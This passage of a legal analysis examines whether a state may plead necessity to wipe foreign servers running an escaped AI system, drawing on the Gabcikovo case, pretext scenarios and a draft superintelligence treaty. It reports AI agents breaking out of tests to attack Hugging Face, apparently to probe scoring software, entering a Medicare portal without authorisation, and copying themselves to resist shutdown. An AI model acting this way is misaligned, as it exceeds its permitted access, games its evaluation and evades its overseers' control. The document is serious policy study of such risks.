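Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that a drone that hit nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. The attacks were part of an armed conflict that had begun the day before with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. They had nothing to do with an uncontrolled AI system, so they are relevant here only for the legal grounds Iran claimed and how others reacted.

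*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and cited the sites' role in supporting American military and intelligence networks. Lawfare adds that Iran accused the US military of using them for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Iran International's *Iran protests to UN and seeks compensation from UAE* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the UN then argued more broadly that self-defence allowed Iran to target any facility used to launch or support attacks on it. He also accused Qatar, Kuwait and the Emirates of letting others use their territory for such attacks, and demanded compensation from the Emirates. In these reported statements, Iran relied on self-defence and blamed the host states, but did not plead necessity.

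The claim had little factual support. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, finds nothing in the public record establishing that the sites were doing military work, and Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes the strikes as likely war crimes. These judgements apply the law of armed conflict, which governs how the parties to a war may fight. Just Security and Buzatu both leave aside whether Iran could lawfully strike targets in those countries at all, which is the question closest to A's problem.

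In *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, adopted on 11 March, the UN Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on six Gulf states and Jordan as a breach of international law. It also deplored the targeting of civilian infrastructure but did not name data centres. AFP (2026) reports that thirteen members voted in favour, while China and Russia abstained because the text left out the American and Israeli strikes. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "blatant misuse" of the Council.

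The Council also affirmed that the states Iran had attacked had a right of self-defence, which the Emirati government stressed in *UAE Welcomes UN Security Council Adoption of Resolution Condemning Iran’s Attacks*. One raid on a power supply is much smaller than Iran's campaign, and B might not be able to show that the raid was an armed attack. But if A uses force to stop the AI system, B may claim a right to use force against A.

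## The case against relying on necessity

Even if State A limits itself to a remote wipe and uses no force, some lawyers are uneasy about letting it plead necessity. They worry that the next government to make the same argument may be exaggerating or lying, and that an innocent host state could do little to expose it. Few of them want to abolish the plea, and most accept that a government in State A's position may face a real emergency.

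### Why a plea without fault is easy to abuse

To take a countermeasure, A has to name a wrongdoer. B can deny the accusation, other governments can check it, and A suffers diplomatically if it turns out to be false. A doesn't have to name a wrongdoer to invoke necessity, and Schaller thinks the main risk of abuse comes from this.

Without an accusation, A's case rests mainly on three claims: its water is in grave danger, it has to act now, and nothing else will work. A holds most of the evidence for all three. The logs from the pumping stations are on A's computers, and A's officials decide what to release. A's engineers estimate how long the water will stay safe. Whether A could have blocked the traffic instead depends on what its cyber agency can do, which A keeps secret.

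B is blameless partly because it knew nothing about the AI system, and for the same reason it can say little at the time to contest what the acting state claims about its servers. Hosts with the best claim to innocence are often in this position. An investigation afterwards may not help much, since a successful wipe erases the evidence of what was running on the machines.

A court could decide whether a plea of necessity is valid, since Article 25 does not make the acting state the sole judge of it. But the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and many states, including the United States and China, have not accepted it for disputes in general. A government that expects never to face a judge risks little more than bad publicity if it exaggerates the facts.

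Lahmann answers that the conditions of Article 25 are strict and must all be met, and that an outsider can test the danger objectively. A dishonest plea should therefore fail. The long list of failed pleas supports him for cases that reach a court, but it is much weaker evidence about operations that never do.

Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, notes that institutions control the use of necessity within a country. If a hiker breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard, a judge can hear the owner's side under rules that a legislature can change. Sloane doubts that international law has reliable equivalents. He does not object to necessity in fields such as international trade, where the rules define it clearly and effective institutions police it, and he does not think the risk of abuse alone justifies rejecting the plea.

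States at first judge for themselves whether they can invoke necessity, self-defence or countermeasures, usually without a court. But a false claim of necessity is easier to make than a false claim of self-defence. A government that lies about self-defence normally has to allege an armed attack, while one that lies about necessity can invent a danger that it averted just in time, which would leave no damage for anyone to inspect.

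### A rogue AI system as a pretext

Some governments may have a strong motive to damage a rival's computing capacity. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss the fear that powerful AI might let one country threaten the survival of others. They say it is far from clear that this is technically possible, but argue that the perception alone could tempt US adversaries to take preventive action. The researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely such a conflict is.

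In a hypothetical case, State X is falling behind its rival, State Y, whose leading AI company is training a new model on 20,000 machines in one data centre. X's cyber agency erases the machines' control software and every saved copy of the half-trained model, which sets the company back four months. The next morning, X announces that an AI system nobody controlled had been running in the data centre and was minutes away from shutting down X's electricity grid. X does not accuse Y of any wrongdoing and offers to discuss compensation. It refuses to publish its evidence because that would reveal how its agency got in.

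X has fitted its story to Article 25. An electricity grid is an essential interest, and a national blackout is a grave peril. X says it did not telephone Y because it had only minutes, and that it wiped all the machines because the copies would have moved if it had wiped only some. When Y's engineers find no trace of a rogue system, X can reply that it erased the trace, and Y has to prove from wiped disks that the system was never there.

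X would very probably lose in court. It bears the burden of proof, and its word alone would not establish the danger. Even if 40 machines did hold rogue copies, X would have to justify erasing the other 19,960 machines and the company's model, because necessity covers only what the danger strictly requires. But X would still have gained its four months, and it might consider them worth even full reparation.

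The version with 40 real copies is probably more dangerous, because X could show other governments true evidence and Article 25 contains no separate test of motive.

Germany's plea for invading neutral Belgium in August 1914 had a similar structure. The Chancellor told the Reichstag that France was ready to invade and that Germany could not wait. Germany had given Belgium twelve hours to answer its demand for passage. He admitted that the invasion was a wrong and promised to make it good once Germany had reached its military aims. Giving notice and promising amends did not restrain Germany. No government could rely on necessity for such an invasion today, because the plea cannot excuse aggression, but that rule does not cover an operation like X's if it falls short of force.

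### Doubts about Article 25 as law

Courts and tribunals usually treat Article 25 as customary law. Sloane thinks they have accepted this too easily. In the Hungarian dams case of 1997, the International Court of Justice held that custom recognises necessity, but it cited only the International Law Commission's draft article. In 2001 the Commission relied on that judgment to support its final text. In 2004 the Court applied Article 25, again without examining what states do. Sloane calls this "institutional circularity" and argues that the article develops the law rather than recording it.

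Schaller accepts that necessity is part of customary international law but criticizes the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which claims to restate existing law without adding to it. Writing in 2017, he knew of no state practice on necessity in response to cyber incidents, so the only practice available came from older disputes about troops, debts, fish and oil. He also thinks the manual's terms are loose enough to encourage excessive use of necessity.

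States may disagree about what counts as an "essential interest". In 2014 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed that communications, energy, health care, transport and water were critical sectors, and some of them added others, such as banking. Schaller expects China and Russia to set different priorities because they understand information security differently. The manual contains no agreed list that would settle these differences.

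He is more troubled by the manual's test for imminence, which treats a harm as imminent when the last opportunity to prevent it is about to pass, even if the harm itself is years away. X could therefore claim that it had to act that night because Y was about to repair the software flaw through which X's agency could get in. The danger would count as imminent because X was losing access, although the AI system had done nothing new. Schaller doubts that this test is part of the customary law on necessity.

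The purpose of unknown code can also be unclear. Malware in a power company's network may be there to spy or to prepare a devastating attack. The legal scholar Caroline Foster has argued for interpreting imminence more broadly where the science is uncertain, as with some environmental harm. Schaller warns that extending this approach to malicious code could seriously increase the risk of escalation. His warning applies at least as strongly to AI agents, because even their developers often cannot predict what they will do next.

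Governments have since partly answered these doubts, though only with statements. In 2023 Lahmann listed seven governments that had said the plea of necessity applies in cyberspace, and he treated their positions as a sign of general acceptance.

Doubts about whether Article 25 reflects custom might not help an innocent host. Schaller's doubts extend to the bar on serious impairment, and Lahmann reports a general view during the drafting that the rule against contributing to the danger was not part of custom either. Both rules limit the plea, so X's case would be easier if custom contained necessity without them. A critic who wants restraint therefore has good reason to defend the text of Article 25, whatever its origins.

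### When the exception becomes routine

Lahmann (2020), in *“Hacking Back” by States and the Uneasy Place of Necessity*, argues that necessity is meant for rare and unforeseen emergencies, whereas serious cyberattacks keep happening and are hard to trace in time because of how the internet works. If states plead necessity for each serious attack, the exception gradually replaces the rule, and states cannot predict when others will respect their territory. *Cyberattacks against hospitals during a pandemic* (2020) likewise calls the plea "hardly a sustainable basis" for responding to cyberattacks.

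Preparing to use the plea of necessity may also make an emergency more likely. To break into foreign servers at short notice, a state usually needs a stock of software flaws that it has found but not reported. Lahmann objects that criminals and hostile governments may discover the same flaws while they remain unfixed. An AI agent looking for machines to copy itself to could also exploit them.

Lahmann and Schaller both propose a special emergency regime for cyberspace, modelled on a treaty about oil spills. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground in 1967, governments expected more such accidents and did not want to rely on general necessity each time. In November 1969 they adopted a convention on when a coastal state may intervene against a foreign ship on the high seas. It requires the coastal state to consult and notify those affected and to weigh the damage its measures might cause.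 It also provides for compensation and dispute settlement.

Schaller would begin with procedural duties of this kind, perhaps in a non-binding code of conduct, because governments usually accept procedural rules more readily than new substantive ones. He expects them to see the benefit, since any state might need to act in an emergency or find another state acting on its servers.

Lahmann's version is more detailed. Except in cases of extreme urgency, the acting state would have to notify both the host state and the server's operator, and could enter the server only if they failed to stop the harmful activity themselves. A neutral body would examine the incident afterwards and order compensation if the acting state had hit an uninvolved system or gone too far. Lahmann applies these rules to the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. Estonia asked Russia to stop the traffic coming from Russian servers,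 and Russia ignored the request. Under Lahmann's rules, Estonia could then have intervened electronically on Russian territory.

The comparison with oil tankers is helpful but limited. A stranded tanker on the high seas leaks visibly, and a coastal state can reach it without entering another country's territory, whereas an AI system in a commercial data centre is hidden and on the host state's soil. Lahmann's outline also provides compensation only for mistakes and excess. State B, whose machines did hold the copies, might therefore get nothing for the damage, while Article 27 at least leaves its claim open.

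Lahmann himself calls reasonable the criticism that clear rules might make hacking back more common. He also notes that states have been sceptical about an independent body to identify the source of cyberattacks. A treaty therefore seems some way off, and until then a state facing an emergency has only the general plea of necessity.

### The danger of leaving no lawful course

If states ruled out necessity altogether, the law would require A to let the harm happen even when its water was failing and B was blameless but unreachable. Few governments would obey. A would more likely wipe the machines and say nothing, or call the AI system's conduct an armed attack. By pleading necessity, A at least commits itself to a specific account of what was in danger and which alternatives it tried, and B can check that account against the facts.

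Ruling out necessity would not stop X either, because a government willing to invent a rogue AI system could also invent an armed attack or deny the operation. X would lose its most convenient excuse, which is some gain, but honest governments would also lose a legal ground for acting.

A critic could reply that A should act if it must and accept responsibility for breaking the law. German constitutional law has a parallel. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a law that allowed the state to shoot down hijacked airliners. According to Lahmann, the judgment implies that extreme necessity might excuse the individuals who gave such an order but could never make the state's act lawful. A could similarly wipe the machines, admit the breach and pay for all the damage.

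If the state that acted (A) admitted a breach instead of pleading necessity, the rule on sovereignty would stay intact and the state hosting the servers (B) would have a clear right to full reparation. But B could also take countermeasures if A delayed payment, and allies that had knowingly helped A might also be responsible. The law would also treat a government that had protected its water much like one that had sabotaged a competitor. Keeping the plea seems better, provided that B gets close to what an admitted breach would have given it, namely prompt payment and a fair chance to test A's account.

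### Safeguards against a false plea

Notice allows the host to help and to copy the contents of the machines before the acting state changes them, so that both sides can examine the copy later. Lahmann reports that in 2021 a UN group of government experts recommended that an affected state notify the state from which harmful activity comes, and that the notified state acknowledge the message. The recommendation is voluntary, and X would avoid it by claiming that it had only minutes to act.

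A would find it harder to justify not publishing its evidence. It can have good reasons to hide how it traced the copies, but those reasons rarely apply to everything it found on B's machines. Since publishing a dangerous AI system would be reckless, A could copy the contents of several machines before wiping them and give the copy to a neutral laboratory under seal. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the copy, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The fingerprint would show that A had not altered the copy later, but checking that the copy was genuine in the first place would still require comparing it with B's own records.

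Reversible means are probably the best protection against a pretext, because they remove most of what a state could gain from one. If X had only suspended the machines, Y's company could have resumed training within days, with its model intact. Suspension also preserves the evidence. A can reasonably go further if the AI system keeps restarting itself, but A should then have to explain why suspension was not enough.

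Article 27 already requires A to stop when the danger passes. This duty would be more effective if A announced at the start what would count as the end of the danger, for example 48 hours without any commands reaching the pumping stations. Otherwise A can keep finding reasons to stay in B's network. B would also need a list of A's changes so that its engineers could check that no access remained.

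Without outside review, none of these measures deters a government that is determined to lie. A permanent court for such cases is unlikely, but a government that endorses necessity in cyberspace could promise now to accept arbitration or a fact-finding commission whenever it relies on the plea. An honest government would lose little by this except some secrecy. If a government refused, other states would have a reason to distrust its next claim of necessity.

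### The "protective actions" clause in a draft treaty

A draft treaty from November 2025 includes several of these safeguards, though for a different danger. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting the development of AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that considers such AI a threat to human survival, and they acknowledge that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist. Article XII of their draft would allow "protective actions" ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes. It relies on self-defence, including pre-emptive self-defence, rather than necessity.

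| | Articles 25 and 27 | Lahmann's emergency regime | Draft treaty, Article XII |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may act** | A state whose essential interest is in danger | A state facing a serious cyber incident, as the regime defines it | Any party to the treaty |
| **Trigger** | Grave and imminent peril | A threat to critical infrastructure | Credible evidence that a state or anyone else is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to |
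| **Steps before acting** | Every other way of protecting the interest, including a request for help if there is time | Notice to the host and the operator, except in extreme urgency | Sanctions, visa bans, an appeal to the Security Council or similar steps, except in emergencies |
| **Public declaration** | None required | Not specified | The purpose, the targets, the conditions for stopping and a promise to stop |
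| **Review** | Only where both states accept a court or arbitrator | A neutral body, afterwards | The treaty's Executive Council |
| **Compensation** | Left open | For a wrong target or excessive measures | Not mentioned in the clause |

The declaration would improve on Article 25, because other governments could hold the acting state to its stated targets and end point. But the state may delay the declaration until security permits. It also does not have to publish the evidence, so X could complete every part of the declaration without showing that a danger existed.

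Review of protective action is the weaker part. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, which are among the states most able to take such action. The Council would approve inspections and amendments by consensus. If the same rule applied to these reviews, either country could block a finding against itself.

If a smaller party accused another of misusing the clause, the accused state would at least have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council found a violation, it could call for sanctions or require the state to give up AI hardware. Losing hardware might deter X more than paying damages would, because X acted to gain an advantage in AI.

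The clause protects bystanders less than Article 25 does. It requires the acting state to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". An operation that disabled a hospital network might satisfy that wording, but a plea of necessity for it would fail. Parties to the treaty would also promise not to retaliate against measured actions that comply with the clause. A host state outside the treaty would keep its ordinary rights, so the acting state would still need a ground in general international law.

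State A could probably not use the clause to stop the copies in B, because the clause is aimed at the creation and deployment of superintelligence, not at every AI system that escapes control. The draft's monitoring provisions might help A more. The treaty would continuously monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are high-end AI chips. Inspectors who already knew what was running in a data centre could confirm an honest government's account or contradict X's. They would not have this information about an AI system running on household devices or on machines below the monitoring threshold.

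## Proving the danger, and the acting state's share in causing it

The honest State A and the dishonest State X would both make much the same claim, that an AI system on foreign servers endangered an essential interest and left no time. A therefore has to prove that the danger was real and imminent, and it must not have contributed to that danger. Both conditions are hard to meet when the danger comes from an AI system, because a private company holds much of the evidence, and the governments closest to such companies are the most likely to have contributed to the danger.

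The leading judgment on both conditions is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997), a dispute over dams in which Hungary's plea of necessity met neither.

### The dams on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of locks and dams on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. The larger power station would be at Gabčíkovo, in Czechoslovakia, and the smaller one at Nagymaros, in Hungary. Hungary told the Court that the plan was to store water in a reservoir and release it through Gabčíkovo twice a day, when demand for electricity peaked. The Nagymaros dam would even out the surges downstream. The two countries were to share the costs and the power equally.

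Work began in 1978. Hungary asked in 1983 to slow it down, mainly for economic reasons, and in early 1989 asked to speed it up again. Three months later, after intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros, and in October 1989 it abandoned that dam. By then the Gabčíkovo half was largely built. In October 1992 Czechoslovakia dammed the river by itself, at a point where it owned both banks, and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the water to Gabčíkovo. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up, and agreed with Hungary to take it to the Court.

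Hungary pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". It feared that the reservoir would stagnate, groundwater would fall across the river plain, and plants and animals there would die out. It also feared that the riverbed below Nagymaros would erode and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. The Court readily accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its natural environment. Both sides filed a great deal of scientific evidence, but the Court declined to decide whose was better because it could reject the plea without doing so.

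Hungary's own papers from 1989 seriously weakened its case. That June, its deputy prime minister told his Czechoslovak counterpart that a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences thought the risk unacceptable but did not know enough about the consequences to say that harm was certain. In its report, the committee called for at least five years of measurements after the completion of Gabčíkovo. The Court held that such uncertainties, however serious, could not on their own establish a peril. The peril must be "duly established at the relevant point in time", and fear of a possible one is not enough.

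The threat to Budapest's water looked more pressing, but the dam could not be its whole cause. Before 1980, people extracting building materials had already deepened that stretch of the riverbed as far as the treaty required. Hungary could also have protected the city's supply by adding gravel to the river below the dam or, at greater cost, treating the river water.

The International Court of Justice added that a state pleading necessity "is not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. Hungary's fears may have been sincere, but sincerity was not enough to establish necessity. Similarly, if A's cabinet is convinced that the water supply is about to fail, its conviction shows good faith but does little to prove the danger.

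The Court found that Czechoslovakia had also acted wrongfully, but only from the moment it dammed and diverted the river. The building work of the previous eleven months was not wrongful, because it took place on Czechoslovakia's own territory and could still have been abandoned if the two sides had reached an agreement. This helps A a little, because A can write and test its wiping tool without breaching any obligation while it waits for State B to respond, provided that it stays out of B's machines.

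### Close in time, or certain to come

The judges treated "imminence" as a synonym for "immediacy" or "proximity", but added that a peril far in the future can also be imminent once it is established that its arrival is "certain and inevitable". On this reading, a dam certain to poison a city's wells in twenty years could be an imminent peril today, while one that only might do so next year is not.

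Arimatsu and Schmitt conclude that imminence depends partly on probability, and they combine this with the last-opportunity test that troubled Schaller. If a state has reliable intelligence that somebody will launch a seriously harmful cyber operation, and reasonable grounds to think it will get no second chance to prevent it, it may be able to act however distant the harm is. The reliability of the intelligence matters a great deal here, because having only one chance to act gives a state a reason to hurry but does not make the harm any more certain.

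In the original version of the invented case, A has little difficulty proving the danger, because the copies are already disrupting its water and it can point to the failing pumps. In a second version, with the other facts unchanged, the copies in B have mapped A's pumping stations and obtained working passwords, but they have sent no commands for two weeks. A's engineers estimate a one-in-ten chance that the copies will cut off the water this month.

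A is now in roughly the position Hungary was in. A's own experts cannot say that the harm is coming, and Arimatsu and Schmitt require the threat to be "objectively likely" or already under way. Many people will find this hard to accept, because a government that heard of a one in ten chance of losing a city's water and waited would look reckless to its own citizens. Germany's position paper helps A only slightly. It lowers the required gravity of the harm as the interest becomes more important for the basic functioning of the state, but it does not lower the required probability.

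A could argue instead that the peril already exists because a system that nobody controls holds the passwords to the waterworks. Any future command is uncertain, but a gas leak is dangerous before anyone strikes a match. The argument has some force, especially if copies elsewhere have used the same kind of access to do damage. But it would also cover many other cases. Spies leave malware in foreign power grids, and on this reasoning each discovery might entitle the victim to enter servers abroad. A could more simply change the passwords. If that works, wiping the machines is not the only way to protect the water, and the plea fails whatever "imminent" means.

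### What the Dutch and German papers require

Under the Dutch statement in CCDCOE's collection, the damage need not have happened yet, but it must be "imminent and objectively verifiable". Someone outside A's government must be able to check the claim, so a minister's word is not enough to support the plea. The statement does not specify who should check it or when.

The German paper requires a state to know less before acting. It allows a state to act before it knows the origin of an operation and without assessing "the total and final damage potential" of the threat. The state should still try to establish the origin so that it can substantiate its grounds for acting.

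These positions can be reconciled because the Dutch condition concerns whether there is a threat, while the German concessions concern how far it will spread and who is behind it. If A can produce records of the commands that reached its pumps, it meets the Dutch condition, even if it does not know how many districts will lose water or who launched the AI system.

The German and Dutch approaches might lead to different results when the damage so far is small and the feared damage is large. Suppose the copies have stopped one pump for ten minutes, and A says they are about to stop the rest. Under the German paper, A can argue that its assessment need not be complete. A Dutch lawyer would want verifiable evidence of the larger danger, such as commands already queued for the other pumps. The Dutch approach seems safer here, since a claim about what an AI system was about to do is what State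 X would invent.

The Czech government requires a peril that is "clearly established on the basis of the evidence reasonably available at the time", wording that closely follows the International Law Commission's commentary. This is probably the most workable standard of the three. A court should judge the peril on the evidence reasonably available when A acted, so A does not lose because of something its engineers could only have discovered a month later. A also cannot rely on a guess that happened to be right.

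The law is less clear if A makes an honest and well-founded mistake. The Commission tolerates "a measure of uncertainty about the future", but this probably does not extend to mistakes about the present, because the Court insisted on the "objective existence" of a peril. If a faulty sensor convinced A that its water was unsafe when nothing was wrong, the plea would probably fail, even if A's belief was reasonable.

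The outcome might be different if the water really was in danger and A was wrong only about the machines, for example because the copies were elsewhere and merely passed their traffic through B. A's mistake would then be about whether its remedy would work. Arimatsu and Schmitt would judge whether a remedy had good enough prospects by asking what a reasonable state would have done in the same circumstances. A could pass that test if it had looked for signs of a relay and found none.

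### What anyone knew in the summer of 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly such evidence becomes available. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. According to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the developers had not expected their models to leave the confined test environment.

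Suppose the target had instead been a state's payment system. On 12 July its engineers might have known that it was under attack and which machines the traffic came from, but they would have had no reliable way of knowing that one American company could contain the agents. Necessity does not require a state to identify the culprit, but a state that does not know who built the system cannot ask the developer to shut it down. The system's origin therefore still matters when a court considers whether the state had any other way to stop the attack.

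The number of agents took longer to establish, and a state that wanted to know it would have waited more than six weeks. The Straits Times article, an AFP report from soon after the attack, refers to two models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. These figures are consistent, because one model can run as hundreds of agents at once.

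After investigating the agents' behaviour and reasoning, METR also concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring software worked. To the victim, it would have looked like an ordinary hostile break-in.

The delay was much longer in the Australian case. Van Benthem recounts on EJIL: Talk! that on 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, without instructions or authorisation to do so. OpenAI did not learn of the intrusion until August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion.

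| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrusion** | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| **Developer learns that its agents were involved** | 20 July | August |
| **Disclosure** | 16 July, by the victim | 10 September, by the developer to the government |

The agents on the German wiki had likewise been posting for weeks before the public heard of them. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April.

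These delays are a problem for a government that wants to prove its case within hours. But none of the incidents came close to endangering an essential interest, and people investigate a failing water supply much faster than an odd login on a web portal. A would see the harm as it happened, but would be slow to learn what was causing it, how many copies existed, and whether somebody could simply switch them off.

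### What only the developer can show

To justify wiping the 300 machines, A needs evidence on four points, and no single party holds all of it.

| What A has to show | What A can find out itself | What B or the data-centre operator holds | What the developer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Location:** the copies run on these machines | The addresses that send the commands, which may only be relays | Rental accounts, network records and the contents of the disks | Records of where the system ran before it escaped |
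| **Copies:** wiping these machines will make a difference | Other addresses that send similar commands | Copies in that building, but not elsewhere | How many agents it started, and how to recognise its model's weights |
| **Capability:** the system can do grave harm | The damage so far | Tools that the system has installed | The results of safety tests, including unpublished ones |
| **Targets:** the system will go on attacking the water supply | Commands and probes that have reached A's systems | Plans or messages that the copies have left on the disks | The system's original task, and logs of its reasoning up to the escape |

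A depends on the developer most for the capability row. A can see what the copies have done, but it cannot easily find out what they could do next. The developer may have tested whether the model can break into industrial control systems, or whether it tries to copy itself when someone starts shutting it down. If so, the results could establish a peril that had been only a vague fear, or show that the model is too weak to do what A's engineers fear.

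A developer's logs, however, do not cover copies running on rented machines that it does not control. The best evidence about those copies is on the disks in B, which A proposes to erase. Anybody can test what a downloadable model such as Qwen can do, but nobody has a list of the people running it, so its developer may know no more than A does about the copies in B.

In the Corfu Channel case, the Court let the victim rely more freely on inference because Albania had exclusive control of the place where the evidence was. A cannot use that reasoning against B, because a private company in State C holds the missing test results and B has no more access to them than A has. A should ask the developer and C's government for them early. If they refuse, A can rely on the words "reasonably available", since it cannot be expected to produce evidence that somebody else is withholding. It would then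 have to use what its own pumps recorded, which may well be enough once the attack has begun but is weak evidence against copies that have done nothing yet.

State A would have far fewer of these problems if the developer were based there. The government there could demand the test results overnight, question the engineers and perhaps order the company to help. But A would then have to explain how the system got loose.

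### When the acting state helped to cause the danger

Under Article 25(2)(b), a state may not invoke necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The International Law Commission's commentary limits this to contributions that are "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". Read literally, the article would bar a state for almost any connection with the danger.

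The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of the rule to Hungary. Hungary had concluded the 1977 treaty after both countries had carried out many technical studies, so it presumably knew what was then known about the risks. Hungary argued that those studies had been inadequate. The judges replied that the parties had considered environmental protection and included articles on it in the treaty. They also noted that Hungary had changed its position on the pace of the work more than once. They acknowledged that Hungary's profound political changes in 1989 may have made it harder to coordinate different views. Still, they held that even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary could not have relied on it, because Hungary "had helped, by act or omission" to bring it about.

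Signing the treaty was lawful, so a contribution does not have to be wrongful. An omission can also count. Hungary was not the only cause, since Czechoslovakia had built half of the project and, according to Hungary, had ignored the ecological dangers. The Court saw no need to examine that complaint, which suggests that a state cannot escape the bar by showing that others also contributed.

The judgment gives less guidance on how large a state's share in causing the danger must be to bar the plea. The plea had already failed because there was no imminent peril, so the judges did not have to set a threshold. Governments have not set one either. In the passages that CCDCOE quotes, only the Netherlands spells out the condition, and it says without qualification that the state must not have contributed. CCDCOE's own definition refers to states that have "substantially contributed". A state could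 rely on the Commission's commentary against the stricter Dutch wording, but it would be unwise to count on a generous reading.

### Three versions of State A

*State A is also the home state.* The company that built the AI system has its headquarters in A, and the copies escaped from a test there. If A's military had commissioned the test, or if the system belonged to A's cyber agency, A would almost certainly be barred from invoking necessity, because its government would have helped create the danger.

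If the company acted on its own, its conduct does not automatically count as A's. A's share in causing the danger then depends on what its government did or failed to do. Suppose the company had told the regulator in March that its model sometimes tried to copy itself out of tests, and the regulator had let the tests go on without further precautions. A's conduct would then look much like that of Hungary, which went ahead with a project even though it knew something about the risks. If A had required sensible precautions and checked them, and the system still got out through a flaw nobody had noticed, it would be much harder to call A's share substantial.

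A's conduct after the escape also matters. If the company reports the escape on Monday and the government does nothing until the pumps fail on Friday, A has helped to create its own emergency, because it had four days to ask B to have the machines switched off.

*State A licensed or funded the developer, which is in C.* A small research grant for unrelated work is surely peripheral, and so is an ordinary subscription for A's ministries. If A paid the company to build an agent that finds and exploits weaknesses in water systems, and that agent escaped, A's contribution is clearly substantial. Most real arrangements would fall between these examples. A court would probably consider whether the money went into the dangerous capability itself, and whether A knew that.

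A licence is a harder case. Suppose A approved the model for use in its own hospitals after requiring the company to submit test results. A's officials then had evidence about the system that later escaped, and decided to allow its use. But A may also have made the system safer by requiring the tests. If every licence counted as a contribution, a government that never examined AI models would be better placed to plead necessity than one that examined them carefully. It makes more sense to ask whether the officials ignored a clear warning.

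*State A has no link to the developer.* A has not regulated, funded or approved the system, so the bar should not apply. But if A had left its waterworks' pump controls on the open internet with the factory password, B's lawyers could argue that A's negligence contributed to the situation of necessity. One missed software update would be incidental, but a ministry's failure to act on three years of audits warning of this exact attack would strengthen their case. Lahmann's worry about software flaws that states keep secret for their own operations also applies here. If the copies got into the pumps through a flaw that A's cyber agency had known about and not reported, A would have contributed to the danger without having any connection to AI development.

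### Whether weak regulation is enough

The most disputed case is that of a home state that passed no law on testing AI agents and whose regulators received no warning before a company's system escaped.

The argument for counting a failure to regulate as a contribution starts from the word "omission" in the judgment on Hungary. The home state was the only government that could have made rules for the developer before the escape. If it chose not to, perhaps because it wanted its companies to move faster than their rivals, it benefited from weak rules. It should not be able to clean up the consequences by breaching the rights of B, which may be a country with no AI industry that had no say in those rules and gained nothing from them.

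This argument has become stronger since the summer of 2026. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP, in The Straits Times article, that it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that a similar incident could have been anticipated, now that such incidents have begun to happen. He was discussing lawsuits against companies, but much the same is true of governments. A state that still had no rules in 2027 could hardly say it had never considered that an AI agent might escape.

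The opposing argument is that every emergency has some gap in regulation behind it. Stricter building codes would have limited the damage from a flood, and stricter banking rules might have prevented a financial crisis. If each gap barred the plea, hardly any government could use it, and the Commission's requirement of a *substantial* contribution would have no effect. There is also no agreed international standard for regulating AI developers, so a court would have to decide which law the home state ought to have passed and find that it would probably have prevented the escape. Even the simpler question of the company's liability is unsettled. In the same Straits Times article, Matthew Tokson, another law professor, describes one camp that would hold AI companies strictly liable for what an escaped agent does and another that would ask whether they had been negligent.

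Arbitrators have disagreed about whether Argentina helped cause its financial crisis of 2001 and 2002. Foreign investors sued over its emergency measures, and Argentina pleaded necessity. The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) found that government policies had contributed significantly to the crisis, and rejected the plea. A year later, the tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* found no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed to it. Both tribunals had years of economic policy to examine, which is more than a court would have on the regulation of AI agents.

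Weak regulation alone is probably not enough to bar the plea under current law. The commentary requires a substantial contribution, and a general failure to legislate is much less direct than Hungary's part in the dams. This changes if the home state's officials have been warned that a particular company's agents have been escaping and do nothing about it, because their failure then goes beyond weak regulation. After the disclosures of 2026, governments of countries with large AI companies will find it harder to say that they have had no such warning.

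### Who could still plead necessity

The leading developers are concentrated in a few countries, mainly the United States and China. If courts applied the bar strictly to home states, the United States could not plead necessity against an escaped American system, nor China against a Chinese one. Each could still plead it against the other's systems, and nearly every other country could plead it against systems from either.

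Denying home states the plea of necessity would be partly fair, because the states that had least to do with the danger would keep it and home states have other means that the rest lack. They can order the developer to shut down whatever it still controls, hand its test results to B and tell B's engineers what to look for. A home state that could not rely on necessity would have a strong reason to do these things first.

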